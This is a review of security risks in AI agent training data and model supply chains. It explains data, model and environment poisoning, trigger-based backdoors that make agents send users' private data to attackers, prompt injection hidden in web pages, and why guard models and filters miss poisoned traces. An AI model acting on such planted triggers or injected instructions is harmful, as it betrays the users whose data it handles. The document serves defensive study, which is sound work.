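# Security review of AI training data and model supply chains

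## How AI agents learn from recorded interactions, and where tampering can enter

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by doing things like clicking through websites, filling in forms, and calling other software and reading the results. Developers usually start with a model that someone else has trained, then train it further on recordings of people or other AI models doing tasks. Much of this material comes from outside the developer's organization, and anyone who can alter it may be able to change what the agent later does. In a security review of the supply chain, a developer, customer or regulator looks for such alterations or tries to establish that nobody had the chance to make them.

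### Building an agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) divides building an agent into three steps: choosing a base model, gathering traces and fine-tuning. The team, mostly at the software company ServiceNow and the Quebec research institute Mila, first posted the study in October 2025 and has since revised it.

A base model is the trained model a developer starts from. It is often an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Microsoft's Fara1.5, a family of web-browsing agents, is a typical case. Microsoft trained all three sizes from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and released the resulting models for download (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara-1.5*, 2026). A developer who builds on Fara1.5 inherits the effects of both Alibaba's and Microsoft's training without having observed either.

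A trace is a recorded sequence of what an agent or person saw and did during a task, used as a demonstration for agents to imitate. For example, Meta began recording its employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in 2026, with occasional screenshots, because its models need real examples of how people use computers, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. By June the company was investigating security concerns about the programme and planned to pause it, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*.

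Human traces are slow and expensive to collect, and they do not always help. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing agent on AgentNet, the largest public collection of human traces, which contains 22,500. The agent's success rate on a test of desktop tasks fell from 26.3% to between 8 and 10%. Training the same agent on material from 93,000 machine-made traces raised the rate to 45.0%.

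Machine-made traces usually come from a teacher model, a strong model whose recorded behaviour is used to train a smaller one. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes this as the dominant pattern among methods that train agents on traces. For Fara1.5, the teacher was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It worked partly on live websites and partly on six sandboxed replicas that the team built for services such as email and calendars. Awadallah and colleagues kept a trace only if it passed three automatic checks, for correctness, efficiency, and whether the agent consulted the user when it should have, but none of these checks was designed to detect sabotage.

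Developers can also buy traces from vendors or download them from public repositories, and in practice they mix sources. For example, about 85% of the Fara1.5 training mix came from the team's own pipeline. Much of the rest came from open datasets, some of which the team found uneven enough to need filtering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, argues that developers should give purchased data extra scrutiny and that vendors still need better ways to prove to buyers that their data is sound.

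The last step is fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on this smaller, specialised dataset.

### One trace, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest blue kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres, and gives it permission to place the order. The shop already has the user's address and card. At each step, a recorder like the one for Fara1.5 would store a screenshot and a shortened web address, then the agent's brief written reasoning, then one action.

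| Step | What the agent sees | What it writes as reasoning | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page | I need to find blue kettles. | Types "blue kettle" into the search box |
| 2 | A list of 24 kettles in no clear order | Sorting by price will bring the cheapest to the top. | Clicks "price, low to high" |
| 3 | The sorted list; the cheapest holds 1.2 litres, the next 1.7 | The first is too small. The second fits. | Clicks the second kettle |
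| 4 | The product page, with a "buy now" button | This matches, and the user has approved the purchase. | Clicks "buy now" |

Boisvert and colleagues write a trace as a series of pairs, $(o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the action that followed it, and $T$ is the number of steps, which is four here.

Training software often cuts a trace into pieces. Awadallah and colleagues treat every step as a separate training sample. The model receives the task and the history up to that point, and must predict the next reasoning and action. The kettle trace would yield four samples. In *HybridCUA* (2026), which describes another computer-use agent, 5,023 traces became 52,227 samples, about ten each. This matters to a reviewer because "1% of the data" can mean 1% of the traces or 1% of the steps. If one step in a ten-step trace is corrupted, counting by traces makes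 the whole trace bad, while counting by steps makes only a tenth of it bad.

During fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's parameters so that the recorded actions become more probable. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), on agents that use software tools, gives a quantity to minimise on average over all the recordings. For a single recording it amounts to

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k \in A} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}).$$

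Here $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the whole recorded interaction in order, $A$ marks the positions of the tokens that the agent itself produced, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token given all the tokens before it. The sum leaves out the tokens that tools returned, but the model still uses them as context when predicting the agent's later tokens. The model therefore learns what to do when it sees a shop's product pages rather than how to reproduce them.

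The formula does not distinguish good actions from bad ones, so training would have made the recorded action at step 4 more probable even if it had been harmful. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and earns a reward for success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes this order, demonstrations first and rewards second, as common. A reward for finishing a task does not penalize harmful actions the agent took while completing it.

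### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data deliberately corrupts it so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary for such attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters.

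Either route can produce a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. That input is the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues write the behaviour of a backdoored agent as

$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o, \\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the attacker's behaviour and $\pi^{*}$ is the ordinary, useful behaviour. A tester who does not know $t$ will almost always be looking at the bottom line.

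Tampering with recorded interactions is a problem of integrity. Information security distinguishes confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has secretly changed it) and availability (the system runs when people need it). Stealing a copy of Meta's recordings of its staff would breach confidentiality but would not harm an agent trained on them, whereas slipping altered recordings into the collection would breach integrity even if nothing leaked. A dataset that anyone can read may still be sound. Encryption and locked-down storage help against theft but do little to stop an authorized contributor from submitting bad traces.

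A backdoor planted through an integrity failure can make an agent hand over its user's private data, which is why Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under both integrity violations and privacy compromises.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies money, which gives them a reason to protect availability, and there is a detailed framework for protecting the confidentiality of model parameters against theft. They know of no equivalent for tampering. As an example of a real attack, they cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used as training data. This gave users a way to bypass the safeguards of its R1 model.

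How often data poisoning happens is unknown. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber security agency, cites research in which around a quarter of organisations had been victims of it. It also warns that poisoning can be hard to detect. Organisations can only report what they have noticed, so the figure is weak evidence that poisoning is either common or rare.

### Three entry points

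Boisvert and colleagues formalise three places where an attacker can get in.

One place tampering can enter is the recorded traces themselves. An attacker poses as a data provider and contributes demonstrations that pair a trigger with a harmful action. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough, so the attacker needs to control only a small share of the dataset.

Tampering can also enter through the base model. An attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it. Even if all the developer's traces are clean, the attack still works if the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

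The third is the environment in which the traces are produced, which is the study's main conceptual addition. In environment poisoning, the attacker tampers with a website or tool that the teacher model will use, without touching the dataset. The tampered content contains instructions to the AI, a technique called prompt injection. If the teacher follows them, the recorder stores a harmful action, and the developer trains a student model on it. In the kettle example, the attacker would be whoever controls the shop's website.

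Ordinary prompt injection hijacks an agent during a single visit, whereas in environment poisoning the student model learns lasting behavior from a single lapse by the teacher. NIST's vocabulary treats poisoned training data as an attack on training and tampered web pages as an attack on a model already in use, but a tampered page can be both when developers collect training data by sending a model out to browse.

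These attackers need little inside knowledge. The study assumes that they know how the agent receives observations and which actions it can take, but public benchmarks and agent frameworks document both. They don't need access to the developer's training run. Environment poisoning depends more on chance than the other two routes, because the teacher has to visit the tampered page and be fooled by it, the trace has to pass the developer's quality filters, and the trigger has to appear again once the student is in use.

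### How the study tested them

The experiments in *Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, use two standard sets of tasks. One is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which the agent works in customer service and a language model plays the customer. The agent has software tools and a written policy to follow. The experiments use its retail tasks, 500 for training and 115 for testing, and its airline tasks, 25 for training and 25 for testing.

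The other set is *WebArena* (2023), which consists of self-contained copies of realistic websites, so changes to live sites do not affect results. *SkillWeaver* (2025) describes it as having 812 tasks across online shopping, forums, software development, content management and maps. Many of these tasks turned out to be impossible to complete, so the study used WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled selection of 165 tasks described in *WebATLAS* (2025).

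The agents started from the open-weight models Qwen 2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. A side experiment used models with up to 32 billion. All are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the results apply most directly to the cheap, specialised agents that developers make by fine-tuning.

For τ-bench, a larger Qwen model attempted the 500 retail training tasks ten times each, and the team kept the successes, which gave 4,000 samples. For WebArena, the team took 45,000 observation-action pairs from an existing dataset. A poisoning rate of 1% means about 40 samples for τ-bench and about 450 for WebArena. Throughout, the main planted behaviour was to send private user data, or a description of the user's task, to the attacker's server when the agent encountered the trigger.

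The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the planted behaviour occurs when its trigger is present. The task success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes. The attacker wants both to be high, because an agent that leaks data but still does its job well gives its owner no reason to investigate. Scoring by task success can miss a leak entirely. For example, τ-bench compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the expected state, and sending a copy of the customer's details elsewhere doesn't change that database.

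### Measuring a check

Any check a reviewer runs has a detection rate, which is the share of poisoned items it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean items it flags.

If 100 of 10,000 traces are poisoned, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will flag 90 poisoned traces and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Someone then has to deal with 585 flagged traces, only about 15% of which are poisoned, and the 10 poisoned traces that the check missed go into training. If the attacker had planted only 10 traces, the same check would flag 9 of them along with about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged traces would be poisoned. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged traces when poisoned traces are rarer.

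A detection rate alone is therefore close to meaningless. A check that flags everything detects 100% of the poison.

### Where a review might look

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to secure their infrastructure, audit their data and models, and monitor the models in use, all at once, but judge that none of these methods is mature. Reviewers with limited time and money have to choose where to start, and there are six main views on this. The first is to screen the recorded traces and remove suspicious ones before training. The second is to audit how the traces were collected, including the websites, tools, people and teacher models that produced them. The third is to rely on hard-to-forge records of provenance, which is the documented origin of data or a model and the changes made to it since. The fourth is to start with the base model, checking that it is the file its maker released and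 tracing its lineage, the chain of earlier models behind it. The fifth is to test the finished model for planted behaviour, regardless of what went into it. The sixth, held by some policymakers, is to rule out certain suppliers by country or owner.

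## Screening the recorded demonstrations before training

The main argument for starting with the recorded traces is that deleting a bad one before training takes only a moment. Once a model has learned from it, somebody has to notice the planted behaviour, work out which data caused it and train the model again, and they cannot undo what the agent did in the meantime.

Computing time may be the smaller part of that cost. Boisvert and colleagues trained each of their web agents in 15 to 20 hours on eight graphics processors, which many companies could afford to repeat. The harder problem is that further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some backdoored agents lost the backdoor after further fine-tuning, some kept all or part of it, and in others the training rerouted the behaviour without removing it. In *Agentic Backdoors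 via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor from the first stage of training survived every later stage. A developer who wants to be sure the backdoor is gone has to start again from clean data, which still requires someone to find the bad traces.

Screening also doesn't require trust in the supplier, because it checks the trace itself and works the same way whether the vendor is honest, careless or hostile. A record of origin is only as reliable as the people who kept it. Screening covers two of the three entry points, since direct poisoning and environment poisoning both leave a harmful action in the recorded data, but it does nothing about a backdoor that arrives with the base model. False alarms also do less harm during screening than after deployment. A developer with 90,000 machine-made traces can throw away a few thousand good ones, but a false alarm in a deployed agent interrupts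 a customer's task.

Developers already screen their traces, but mostly for reasons other than catching poisoned data. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team including researchers at the Chinese company Tencent cleaned traces of software and office work. The team used fixed rules and a language model to reject traces with broken formatting, unfinished tasks, or too much repetition and error. It also replaced sensitive identifiers with consistent stand-ins, and dropped harmful tasks and traces with unresolved privacy risks. A poisoned trace could pass most of these checks, because it can be a tidy record of a harmless, completed task. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety screening of collected agent data as urgently needed and effective defence as an open problem.

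### How the checks work

**Fixed rules.** The simplest check compares each trace with a list of what it may contain. For the kettle shop, a reviewer might list the tools an agent needs and the destinations to which it may send data. Software then extracts every tool call and destination from each trace and drops any trace with an entry not on the list. This rule would catch an extra step in the kettle trace that sent the buyer's address to an unrelated server, however harmless the surrounding text looked.

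Boisvert and colleagues did not test screening with a list of permitted destinations. Such a list would probably have caught their main planted behaviour, since the attacker's server would not have been on it. But they point out that where outgoing traffic is restricted, an attacker could choose a different goal, such as deleting data or changing permissions. The list is also much easier to write for a sandbox with six replica services than for an agent that browses the live web.

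Rules can match words as well as destinations. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, wrote 25 patterns to catch any mention of deleting or destroying things, and discarded every trace that matched. In three runs the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 traces. It still missed a call to a tool that purges records, because one pattern handled word boundaries incorrectly.

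A **guard model** is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The reviewer feeds in a trace, or one step of it, and the model returns a verdict, sometimes with a category. The pipeline drops whatever the model flags. Guard models are free to download and quick to run, and the reviewer doesn't have to describe the attack. Most were built for chatbots, though. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that well-known models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard judge the safety of a prompt or a response, and researchers have only recently extended the role to agents.

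A **language-model judge** is a general-purpose model that screens data using instructions the reviewer writes. One judge prompt in the study by Boisvert and colleagues requires a risk score between 0 and 1, a verdict on whether to allow the content, and the reasons. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with different amounts of knowledge. The basic judge read 1,000 samples and listed suspicious themes, then removed matching samples from the dataset. The better-informed judge received a full description of the attack, which no real reviewer would have.

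A judge can take instructions that a guard model can't, including the user's goal and the company's policy, but it costs more per trace. It also reads the trace as text, so any instructions an attacker has left there for an AI reach the judge too.

A model can also repair data instead of rejecting it. Draganov and colleagues had a model rewrite every answer in a dataset to try to remove anything hidden in the phrasing. This method could be applied to only part of an agent trace, because the written reasoning at each step can be reworded, but clicks and tool calls must stay exactly the same to work.

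**Outlier detection.** An embedding model turns each trace into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each trace is then a point in space, and software looks for points that lie apart from the rest. In a method called spectral signatures, it computes the average of all the points, $\mu$, and the direction $v$ along which they spread out most. Each trace $x_i$ then gets the score

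$$s_i = \big((x_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the reviewer removes the traces with the highest scores. The idea is that if poisoned traces share something that clean ones lack, this shared feature may be what stretches the cloud of points. Related methods sort the points into groups and distrust an unusually small one, or make random cuts through the data and count how many it takes to separate a trace from all the others. An odd trace comes loose after only a few.

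Methods that look for unusual demonstrations don't require the reviewer to know what an attack looks like, but they can flag harmless demonstrations and miss harmful ones. A legitimate refund in a rare currency may stand out, while one bad step in a trace of forty may not, because the other 39 steps dominate the statistics for the whole trace.

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested statistical screens on recordings from simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot. One screen checked for single records that deviated from a model's predictions, and another added up small deviations over the length of a recording, but neither stopped the attack. This evidence is indirect for our purposes because the recordings consist of measurements rather than text, and because the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's model in the main experiments.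 The screens also had not been adapted to this attack.

**Comparison with a clean reference set.** A reviewer who has data they trust can ask how the new data differs from it. The version in *Phantom Transfer* counts words. For each word $w$ it computes

$$r(w) = \frac{n_{\text{new}}(w)}{\max\big(1,\, n_{\text{ref}}(w)\big)},$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ are the number of times the word occurs in the new data and in the reference set. The 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose the two sets are about equally large. A word that occurs 9,000 times in one and 8,500 times in the other has a ratio near 1, but a word with 300 occurrences against 2 has a ratio of 150, and samples containing it come under suspicion. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the check flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset.

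Screening works well on crude attacks. On a standard backdoor dataset, counting words caught every poisoned sample with no false alarms, and the basic judge caught them all with 6% false alarms. It helps to run more than one kind of check, because on another dataset the word count caught no poisoned samples, while a judge told what to look for caught them all.

**Planting known bad samples.** The last method tests the filter itself. A reviewer adds traces known to be bad, runs the filter, counts how many it flags, and removes any it missed before training starts. Banerjee and Aarne, who call this canary testing, are concerned that an insider or intruder could replace the filter with a weaker one or corrupt the data used to develop it. If the filter suddenly misses samples it used to catch, this kind of tampering may be the reason.

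They also want developers to keep secret how their filters work, since an attacker who knows can adjust the poisoned data until it passes. They suggest requiring several people to approve any change to a filter, and dividing knowledge of the pipeline between teams. They concede that dividing knowledge this way slows people down and concentrates power in the few who know the whole system.

Planted samples can only show how well a filter catches the kinds of problems the reviewer thought of. Dang and colleagues tested their judge this way before using it, and it flagged all five destructive examples and passed all three harmless ones. But a judge that catches only 55% of such destructive examples would still flag all five one time in twenty. The problem in their data also turned out to be of a kind that the examples didn't cover.

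### How four guard models did

*Malice in Agentland* reports the most direct test of screening on agent traces. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guard models over their poisoned datasets without tuning them for the purpose: IBM's Granite Guardian, ServiceNow's AprielGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Each cell of the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

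| Guard model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

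No model caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. Most were about as likely to flag a clean trace as a poisoned one, which makes a flag nearly worthless as evidence. AprielGuard was a partial exception on the web data, where it was five times as likely to flag a poisoned trace as a clean one but still missed 97% of the poisoned traces.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised false alarms on 51.8% of the clean τ-bench data. Customers in τ-bench give their addresses and payment details because the shop needs them, and the model flagged this personal information whether or not anything was wrong.

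At least on the environment-poisoned data, a model got credit only if it flagged the turn containing the planted content. GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a poisoned conversation for the wrong reason, such as a credit card number earlier on, and this counted as a miss. Its detection rate therefore probably understates how much poison a developer would remove by discarding every flagged conversation. But that developer would also lose around half of the clean data and would not learn what was wrong with the poisoned conversations.

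The one good result is that AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web traces with no false alarms. These traces still contained the text that had misled the teacher model, and a guard model is more likely to recognize such text than an ordinary-looking action in the wrong place. But the result is hard to rely on, because AprielGuard caught only 9.7% on the τ-bench version of the same attack and wrongly flagged 6.5%, and the other three models did no better on the web traces than before.

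Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught no environment-poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions misled the guards as they had misled the teacher. That may be right, but the two models had caught 1% or less of the directly poisoned traces, so their detection rates could hardly have dropped further.

Even removing 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would have left more than 370 in the training set, and in the team's other experiments, 225 were enough for the planted behaviour to begin to appear.

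### Why the guards missed it

Whether an agent is leaking data or doing its job depends on what the user asked for, which may be thirty steps earlier in the trace. A tool call that sends a customer's address to a courier can look almost identical to one that leaks it to a stranger.

The same is true of nearly everything an agent does. In the kettle trace, clicking "buy now" is fine because the user gave permission to place the order. If the user had only wanted to compare prices, the same click on the same page would be an unauthorized purchase.

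According to Boisvert and colleagues, the basic flaw in the defences they tested is that they look at inputs and outputs in isolation, while the harm lies in how an action fits with the user's goal and the rest of the interaction. The false alarms on τ-bench fit this explanation well, since a guard model that took the task into account would not flag a shop for handling addresses. But the experiments don't isolate the cause, because the team did not test whether the same guard models improved when given the user's goal and the full history. The models might have failed anyway, because nobody had trained them on this kind of sabotage.

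### Judging the whole trace against the user's goal

Several groups have started building checks that look at the whole interaction. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, defines a trace as unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, including steps in the middle that don't show in the final answer. An agent that leaked the buyer's address and then reported "I have ordered your kettle" would pass a check on its last message but fail this one.

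AgentDoG is a guard model trained on full traces, and it comes with a benchmark called ATBench. It is meant to explain its verdicts by identifying where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm followed. For a leak through a tampered shop page, these might be an instruction hidden in the page, an action without the user's consent, and a loss of privacy. A reviewer could do more with this explanation than with a bare "unsafe", because the source of the risk shows which website or tool to investigate.

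ATBench is hard for ordinary guards. According to *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model has to consider the available tools, the intermediate calls, the environment's responses and the agent's final action. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard classified 53.2% of ATBench traces correctly, which is close to guessing. Its F1 score, which is high only when a guard catches most unsafe traces with few false alarms, was 7.3 out of 100. Llama Guard 3 was right 47.9% of the time. These results support the diagnosis that guards built for chat do badly on traces. AgentDoG, which was trained on whole traces, outperformed existing guard models on ATBench and two other benchmarks, so such training seems to help.

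Another approach checks the agent's actions against the user's request. *PlanGuard* (2026) gives a separate planning model only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and has it list the actions the task requires. This planner never sees web pages or tool results, so nothing planted there can influence it. When the agent tries to act, software compares the action with the plan and approves it if it matches exactly. Otherwise, another model decides whether the difference is a harmless variation, such as a date in a different format, or a departure from what the user wanted.

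PlanGuard is a defence for agents in use, but the same comparison would work on recordings. For the kettle task, the planner would list a search, a sort, a product page and a purchase, but not sending the address to an outside server. The comparison would work less well for tasks whose steps can't be planned in advance, which include a lot of web browsing. For these tasks, a strict comparison would raise many false alarms, and a lenient one would leave most of the checking to the second model.

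The benchmarks measure whether a guard can recognize an agent going wrong, and none of this evidence comes from tests on poisoned training data. The benchmarks also usually contain many wrong examples. In the multi-agent traces that *UniGuard* describes, for example, between 41 and 49% of each category is unsafe. In a poisoned training set, the share might be 1% or much less, and most flags could then be false alarms. Attackers who know that a developer reviews whole traces may also look for actions that seem to serve the goal.

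*Malice in Agentland* provides one discouraging example, in which all 1,242 poisoned samples passed a review of traces against goals. The web traces for its environment-poisoning experiment came from agents that browsed websites without a task. A language model then wrote a goal to fit what each agent had done, another model scored how well the trace and the goal matched, and only high-scoring traces went into the training set. The scoring model was used to find useful demonstrations, not sabotage, so better instructions might have improved the screening. But some of the difficulty would remain, because a goal written afterward to match the actions can't serve as an independent standard for judging them.

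### When there is no harmful action left to find

Every check so far assumes that a bad trace contains something bad. Three studies from 2026 suggest that this is not always true.

Draganov and colleagues produced poisoned data that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested. Their data consisted of short questions and answers, so the result may not apply to agent traces. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

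Dang and colleagues trained a teacher agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file when archiving it would do. The teacher then produced traces of harmless tasks, like listing directories and writing reports. The team used a keyword filter to remove every trace that mentioned anything destructive, then trained a student agent on the rest. On tasks where either deleting or keeping was reasonable, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

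Part of that rise came from the style of the traces rather than from deletion. The traces were short and decisive, and students trained on such material tend to act without investigating first. To separate the two effects, the team trained another teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. In a simulation where agents could investigate before acting, the destructive teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

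The language-model judge did not help. It removed one of the 1,200 traces (the record-purging call that the keyword filter had missed), and the students' average rate of destructive first choices rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. That increase is probably noise, because the same procedure gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8% with different random seeds.

Dang and colleagues could not find out what carries the preference. The filter itself may contribute. Removing so many traces changes which tasks remain, and the student could learn from the pattern of what is missing even if every remaining trace is clean. A judge that looks at traces one by one would not detect that pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models picked up the preference even when the filter removed little.

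Comparing whole datasets might reveal more. A simple classifier that only counted words could tell the destructive teacher's traces from the original model's every time. But the harmless control teachers wrote in the same clipped style, so this difference alone would flag them too. Given one trace from the destructive teacher and one from the reversible teacher, a classifier based on phrasing still ranked the destructive teacher's as more suspicious about 85 to 88% of the time. To make such a comparison, a reviewer would need a clean dataset made in almost exactly the same way, and few will have one.

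Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present, which is much closer to a real backdoor. Its students did not inherit the behaviour at all. This may be the most interesting result for security, but they caution that this teacher had learned the behaviour less thoroughly, so a stronger version might still pass to students.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, asked a similar question about traces that originally contained harmful actions. A language model generated about 1,000 traces in which an agent sometimes took harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. In a second version, a model had removed all these actions. A third dataset contained traces that were harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and measured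 how often each resulting model leaked confidential information in a fictional scenario.

| Training data | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Traces with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| Same traces, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Traces generated as harmless | 15.5% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made practically no difference. Dixit concludes that the bad disposition is spread through the whole trace rather than confined to the harmful steps. The comparison with the harmless traces supports this, but it also shows that much of the effect comes from training on this kind of generated material, whether or not it is harmful. Traces that were harmless from the start account for a little over half of the increase.

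The study is limited to one model and one prompt per scenario, its traces contain no written reasoning, and a language model scored the results. The fine-tuned models also showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so the change was narrow. Dixit measured a general shift in behaviour rather than a deliberately planted backdoor, and such a shift is easier to notice in testing than a response to a secret trigger.

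Still, which model wrote the traces matters for screening. Dixit had two models generate traces from the same tasks and instructions. Both sets were harmless, so a filter for harmful actions would have passed them. Training on the traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led to leaks in 15.5% of cases, compared with 11.0% for those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

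## Auditing how interaction data is collected

Suppose a reviewer finds a trace in which an agent, halfway through buying a kettle, sends the customer's address to an unfamiliar server. The shop's page may have contained instructions that misled the teacher model, a contractor may have recorded the step on purpose, or someone may have edited the file afterwards. The trace can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the page was the cause, for instance, every other trace from that shop is suspect. Those who favor starting with the collection process argue that a finished dataset omits most of the conditions under which it was recorded, so a reviewer has to examine those conditions directly.

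Tampering at the source also tends to produce clusters of poisoned traces, since one altered website can affect every trace that passes through it. A reviewer who identifies the site can remove all of those traces, including the ones that look harmless. Even a guard model that misses many poisoned traces, as AprielGuard did, can help with this. If the tampering is limited to a few pages and the developer knows which pages each agent visited, reviewers can use the flagged traces to identify the altered pages, then find the traces the guard missed by checking which other agents visited those pages.

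### What tampered pages and tools did to the student

The best evidence for this view is the environment-poisoning experiment. For the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, Boisvert and colleagues tampered with the output of one software tool that the teacher used. For the web tasks, they added instructions to pages in a form that the teacher's software read but a person would not see. The instructions misled the teacher, poisoning 200 of 4,000 samples for τ-bench and 1,242 of about 54,000 for the web. The team then fine-tuned a student model on each set and showed it the same instructions.

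| | τ-bench (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) | WebArena (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The student models got better at their ordinary tasks while they learned to leak data. Guard models that monitored them during those tasks did little to stop the attack. On the web tasks, it still succeeded 84.6% of the time with one guard and 92.7% with another, and on τ-bench it succeeded every time with either guard.

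The 1,242 poisoned web samples all passed the pipeline's two automated quality filters, so such filters can let poison through. The share they let through can't be calculated from this count, because it excludes any poisoned samples the filters blocked.

The attack resembles ordinary prompt injection in that the student sees the attacker's instructions again at test time. Untrained students sometimes obeyed those instructions, but students trained on the teacher's lapses almost always did, which suggests that the training had an effect beyond prompt injection. However, the baseline was a model with no fine-tuning, rather than one fine-tuned on clean traces. The untrained web student could complete fewer than 1% of its tasks, so it may have ignored some of the attacker's instructions because it was bad at following any. The effect of the poison on the web tasks could therefore be smaller than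 the rise from 41% to 91.7%.

The experiment also doesn't show how easily a real attacker could reach 2.3% of a developer's traces, because the team controlled the environment. An outsider has a better chance if the developer collects traces from a few popular sites than from thousands of obscure ones.

### Carrying out an audit

Boisvert and colleagues call for data curation methods that take the environment into account, but leave developing them to future work. Much of what a reviewer would need is already in general supply chain guidance, notably *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS. An audit that adapts this guidance to recorded traces might go as follows.

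The audit starts with a list of every site and tool that the agents used. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source, its exact version and origin, and every change made in processing. For the kettle task, the list would include the shop, the payment page and any outside service that supplied part of a page. The recorder in that task stored a shortened web address, which might not be enough to find the page again.

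The developer also has to save what the agent reads during collection, because pages change. Some agents read a page's underlying code or a text outline of it, and either can contain material that the browser never displays. A screenshot would miss this material, which is the kind that misled the teacher in the web experiment. For an agent that sees only screenshots, the screenshots are a complete record. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If each step took two megabytes, 54,000 steps would need about 108 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

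The machine that runs the agent should also log every server it contacts, using software that the agent can't alter. The trace contains only the actions that the recorder captured, but a network log also covers traffic from the recorder itself and from any other program on the machine. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests building a profile of normal activity and investigating departures from it, such as unexpected calls to the network or file system. An agent buying a kettle should contact the shop, its payment provider and perhaps an image server. This check is good at catching leaks, but it would miss an agent that cancelled the customer's other orders, because the agent would connect only to the shop.

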